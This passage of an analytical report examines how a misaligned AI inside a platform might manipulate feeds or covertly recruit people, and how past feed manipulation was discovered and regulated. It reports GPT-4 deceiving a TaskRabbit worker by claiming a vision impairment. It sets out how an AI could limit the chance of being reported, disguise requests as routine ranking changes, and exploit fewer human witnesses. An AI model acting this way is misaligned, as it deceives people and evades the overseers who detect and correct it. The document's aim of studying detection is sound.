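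A separate Iranian campaign, rated 4, used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The outlets' editors were proxies too, since they supplied an audience and a reputation that the operators lacked. The operators also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which got few likes, views or replies. In another 2026 report, OpenAI described accounts from China that criticised the construction of American data centres, and saw no sign that they had shifted public opinion.

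The campaigns that worked through real institutions therefore seem to have done better than those that relied on fake accounts. An AI that controlled a feed could give fake accounts the reach they lacked in these campaigns. But it would still lack the trust that readers place in a newspaper or a school, unless it also worked through such institutions.

### Paid sabotage and errands for AI

Russian operators have also recruited people online to commit serious crimes. In March 2024, arsonists set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British man, had made contact with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, on Telegram. He arranged the attack for the group and found others to carry it out. A London court jailed him for 17 years in October 2025. A month later, a Lithuanian court sentenced a Ukrainian teenager to more than three years for a fire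 at an IKEA store in Vilnius. Prosecutors said that Russian military intelligence was behind the Vilnius attack and that the recruits had been promised money and a car.

These cases show that a hidden operator can get strangers to take large risks without meeting them. They can't be used to estimate a success rate, because courts see the people who went along, not those who ignored or reported an approach. The operators also had state backing. An AI would need its own source of money, and its paid recruits could sell what they knew to someone else.

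AI systems can already hire people for small tasks. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. Researchers used the website on the model's behalf. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has let AI agents openly book people for paid errands.

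Someone who knowingly runs an errand for software has shown that they will work for it for pay, but not that they will break the law or keep a secret for it. The TaskRabbit worker did not know they were working for software, and the task seemed harmless to them, so their case is much closer to the research centre than to the arson.

### Reach and secrecy

The open campaigns reached millions of people, asked little of them, and made clear who was asking. Most succeeded or failed for reasons that had little to do with the message. The covert campaigns got a few people to do salaried work, stage public events or commit crimes. Those involved in the research centre and the rallies did not know whom they were helping.

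An AI inside a platform company could combine some of the advantages of both. It could use the company's data on its users to find sympathisers, then approach a few of them privately instead of broadcasting to everyone. But each approach might lead somebody to report it. The table shows simple invented cases in which 5% of people agree to help and each person decides independently whether to report.

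| People approached | Expected recruits | Chance of no report if 1 in 100 reports | Chance of no report if 1 in 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 5 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.004% | 37% |

An operator who makes a strange request can approach only a few dozen people before somebody probably reports it. If the request looks like an ordinary job, the operator can approach many more, because people see nothing obvious to report. The platform's data would help most by letting the AI choose people who were likely to agree, so that it could approach fewer of them.

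A few recruits would do little to win an election or pass a law, which takes thousands of votes or a majority of legislators, but they could be enough for a task that one person with the right access can perform. Some of these tasks would be easier for the AI to disguise than others. An engineer asked to switch off a safety monitor would want to know why, but one asked to approve a routine-looking change to a ranking system might do it without realising that anyone had recruited them.

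## How manipulation by a platform has come to light

The engineers who approve changes to a ranking system are well placed to notice suspicious ones. When companies have secretly interfered with a feed, outsiders have usually learned the details from staff or the company itself. An AI's manipulation would have to go unnoticed or unanswered until it had worked, so it matters how soon people discovered past interference and whether the discovery stopped it.

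### The boost to Elon Musk's posts

On Sunday 12 February 2023, Musk and President Biden both tweeted support for the same Super Bowl team. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. Musk flew back to the San Francisco area that night to demand answers, according to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relied on internal documents and people familiar with the events. About 80 people worked on the problem, and Musk's deputies told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

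By Monday afternoon, Twitter had deployed code that boosted Musk's tweets by a factor of 1,000 and exempted them from the rules that stop one account from flooding a feed. A boost of this size would raise a post's score from 0.01 to 10. In the earlier example, posts competed with scores of about 0.3.

Users noticed the same day, because a dozen or more of Musk's tweets and replies filled their feeds. They could not tell whether this was a fault or a decision until Platformer's sources explained it. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Is Making Sure You See His Tweets* (2023) had quoted the explanation by Tuesday evening, about two days after the Super Bowl.

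After the boost was exposed, Musk responded with a joke, and Twitter reduced the boost but did not remove it, at least at first. Musk, like Durov at Telegram, had nobody above him who could stop him, whereas an AI acting without permission would have people above it who could.

### TikTok's heating button

In January 2023, Forbes reported that staff at TikTok and its parent company could guarantee a chosen video a certain number of views, a practice they called "heating". According to Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button*, Forbes spoke to six current and former employees and saw internal documents. Heated videos made up 1% to 2% of daily views, according to one of the documents.

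TikTok replied that heated videos made up about 0.002% of videos in American feeds, Deseret News reported. If TikTok counted each video once, both figures could be right, and the average heated video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. If it counted views, the figures conflict, unless they cover different countries or periods.

TikTok said it used heating to vary what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators, and that only a few US-based staff could approve it for American users. Forbes's sources said the company also used it to attract influencers and brands, and that some employees had abused it. This shows that insiders could push selected videos into people's feeds, though not that they did so for a political campaign. The public learned how this worked from other insiders.

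### The documents Frances Haugen took

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing stories based on them that September, and she testified to the US Senate in October.

Some of the documents concerned a ranking change that Facebook had announced in January 2018, saying it would favour posts that got friends and family talking. The company had not published the weights, which gave 1 point to a like, 5 to a simple reshare and 30 to a significant comment. Facebook's researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage and misinformation. Staff of one Polish party told the company that the change had led them to increase the share of their posts that were negative from half to 80%.

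Facebook said that the coverage misrepresented its research and motives. The documents describe a company pursuing engagement and struggling with the side effects, so this was not a secret plan to favour a party. But the public did not learn what the company knew for more than three and a half years, even though many employees could read such material on Facebook's internal network. Wide access among staff therefore does not guarantee a quick leak.

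| Case | How the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Boost to Musk's posts | Users saw the effect, and insiders explained the cause | About two days |
| TikTok's heating | Current and former staff talked to a journalist | Unknown |
| Facebook's 2018 weights | An employee copied documents | More than three and a half years |
| Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotional posts | The researchers published a paper | Nearly two and a half years |

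### The cases nobody found

This table omits manipulation that stayed secret. Four known cases would suggest about four unknown ones if outsiders eventually learn of half of all such episodes, or about 76 if they learn of one in 20. We can't tell from the known cases which rate is closer to the truth.

The delays are probably misleading too. A change made in 2025 that takes four years to surface is not on the record yet, so the record undercounts slow discoveries. The one quick discovery involved an obvious boost, whereas most participants in the re-ranking experiment on X said they had noticed no effect. The record is good evidence that people soon notice a crude boost, but it provides very little evidence of how often they miss a subtle one.

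### What European law lets outsiders check

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders ways to investigate a platform without waiting for a leak. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections and public debate (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

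The companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give researchers access to public data. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data. The European Commission can demand explanations of a ranking system and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. These rules apply to public feeds and large public channels, but not to private chats.

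The risk assessments depend on what a company chooses to assess. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, even though X had built it into its service. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got the chatbot to produce at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. If a company can leave a chatbot used by millions out of its report, it might also leave out an AI agent that only its engineers see.

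Even a poor assessment can be useful later, because it records the company's position. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission pointed out that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports.

Enforcement is slow. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that the Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, after a two-year investigation. The fine covered misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Data access matters most here, because without it outsiders cannot easily measure what a feed shows. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital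 Services Act* reports that X had 90 working days to fix its data access and advertising archive.

X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The government argues that the Commission overreached by pursuing American companies, and Musk personally, outside its jurisdiction. The Commission told the Associated Press that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

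The fine left open whether X's ranking is safe. In January 2026, the European Commission extended its 2023 inquiry to cover that question (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). PPC Land reported that the Commission is examining the switch to Grok-based ranking, among other things.

The Commission has got further with TikTok's feed, issuing a preliminary finding in November 2026 that TikTok had failed to assess how its recommendations draw people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, such as clips about weight loss. It wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time when it chooses videos, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The investigation had begun more than two years earlier. At that pace, an investigation under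 the DSA could expose manipulation that lasted for years, but would probably come too late to stop manipulation that needed only weeks.

### What X's published code is worth

Anyone can read X's ranking code, but the company has released fewer updates to it than promised. When Twitter published the code in 2023, it said it would update it regularly (DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up*), but according to Social Media Today, it did not. In January 2026, Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on each change. Four months later, the repository still contained only the original upload (BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise*).

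An update followed on 15 May and another in August, and Mick's comparison of the ranking weights implies at least one more by early December. On a four-week schedule, there would have been about 11 updates by then.

The releases became more useful. In January, PPC Land found neither the code for choosing advertisements, which Musk had promised, nor a history of earlier changes. X's documentation shows that the May update added an advertising module and a small trained model. Outsiders can therefore run a version of the system, but the small model has two layers and may not rank posts as the full one does. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* says the August code also covered the filters for problematic content. Later releases include numerical weights, so outsiders can follow changes to them.

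Published code would be a good way to find something like the 2023 boost, since a line that multiplies one person's score by 1,000 is easy to recognise. It is much less useful for finding a slant the model has learned. An expert comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his views into the ranking. If angry posts get more engagement and right-wing accounts post more of them, a model trained on engagement will favour those accounts anyway. It would also be hard to prove that anyone intended such a slant.

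Readers also need to know whether X actually runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and let outside reviewers compare it with the running system, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). Such a comparison would make the code much stronger evidence. But on 25 July, IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reported that X had not named any auditors or explained how an audit would work.

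### American law after *Moody v. NetChoice*

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA's risk assessments and audits, and its Constitution limits what lawmakers can demand of platforms. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

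The majority also said that selecting and ordering other people's posts can be expression, which the First Amendment protects. A state may not make a platform change its mix of views just because the state prefers a different one. A company that favours one candidate in its feed is therefore probably within its rights, much as a newspaper would be, unless it breaks some other law.

The Court left open whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners leave decisions about content to an AI. An owner would struggle to defend a slant as the company's own speech if an AI had introduced it against the owner's wishes. But investigators would first have to discover the slant and work out where it came from.

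Governments can require companies to disclose some facts, but the limits are unclear. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

### What each check can see

The checks examine different things, so a platform could pass one and fail another.

| Check | What it can show | Where it depends on staff |
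|---|---|---|
| Published code | Written rules and weights | Staff decide what to publish and whether it matches the running system |
| Outside audits with test accounts or browser extensions | What some users see | Hardly at all |
| Researcher data access | What many users see and do | Staff supply the data |
| Risk assessments and audits | What the company says it knows and does about a risk | Staff write the assessments and answer auditors' questions |
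| Randomised experiments | Effects on beliefs or behaviour | Staff run the largest ones |
| Leaks and internal documents | Intent, and what the company knew | Almost entirely |

Intent is the hardest thing to establish from outside a platform. The audits in Germany and the study of Musk's reach in 2024 measured what people saw, but could not show whether anyone had ordered it. Platformer was able to show that an order had been given because people who knew about it talked.

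### If AI agents replace the people who might talk

If AI agents did more of the work, fewer people might know about a hidden change. Suppose each person who knows has a 3% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. If 80 people know, as in the project to boost Musk's posts, the chance that at least one talks is 91%. If five know, it is 14%. The 3% is invented, and fear or loyalty can keep a whole team quiet, but a hidden change is generally more likely to be exposed when more people know about it.

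Staff can also object before anything happens. The week before the boost, Platformer reported that Musk had fired an engineer who told him views of his posts were falling partly because people had lost interest in him. The objection failed, but only someone who understood the system and was willing to contradict the boss could have made it. People still approve most of the agents' changes at Google, Meta and Kuaishou. If companies cut those reviews, they would lose potential objectors as well as witnesses.

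If a misaligned AI were behind the manipulation, investigators would lose evidence of intent most of all. They can question an engineer about an instruction and compare the answer with a colleague's, but the AI might have acted without an instruction, and there might be no human who knew its aim. Investigators also could not treat several copies of the same model as independent sources, since the copies might share that aim.

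On the other hand, software can leave a much fuller record than a conversation between colleagues. An agent's logs can show which data it read, what code it changed and which experiments it ran, even years later, when engineers may have forgotten the details. YouTube's experiment journal already stores configurations and their results. Investigators could also use A/B test records to check whether a change had made a subject less visible.

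These records help only if companies keep them, protect them from the agents whose actions they record, and let someone independent read them. According to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s X to open source new algorithm in seven days*, the Commission ordered X to keep records about its algorithms and the spread of illegal content, and has extended that order to the end of 2026. Investigators would also need records of what people saw, because the live tests in the companies' papers mostly tracked engagement.

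AI could also make the reading easier. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, put X's August release at more than 300,000 lines, far more than most volunteers would read unaided. Regulators could use AI to examine internal logs, as Mick does with X's public code, but they would need a legal right to obtain the logs and a reason to look. Journalists knew where to look in the boost and heating cases because employees told them.
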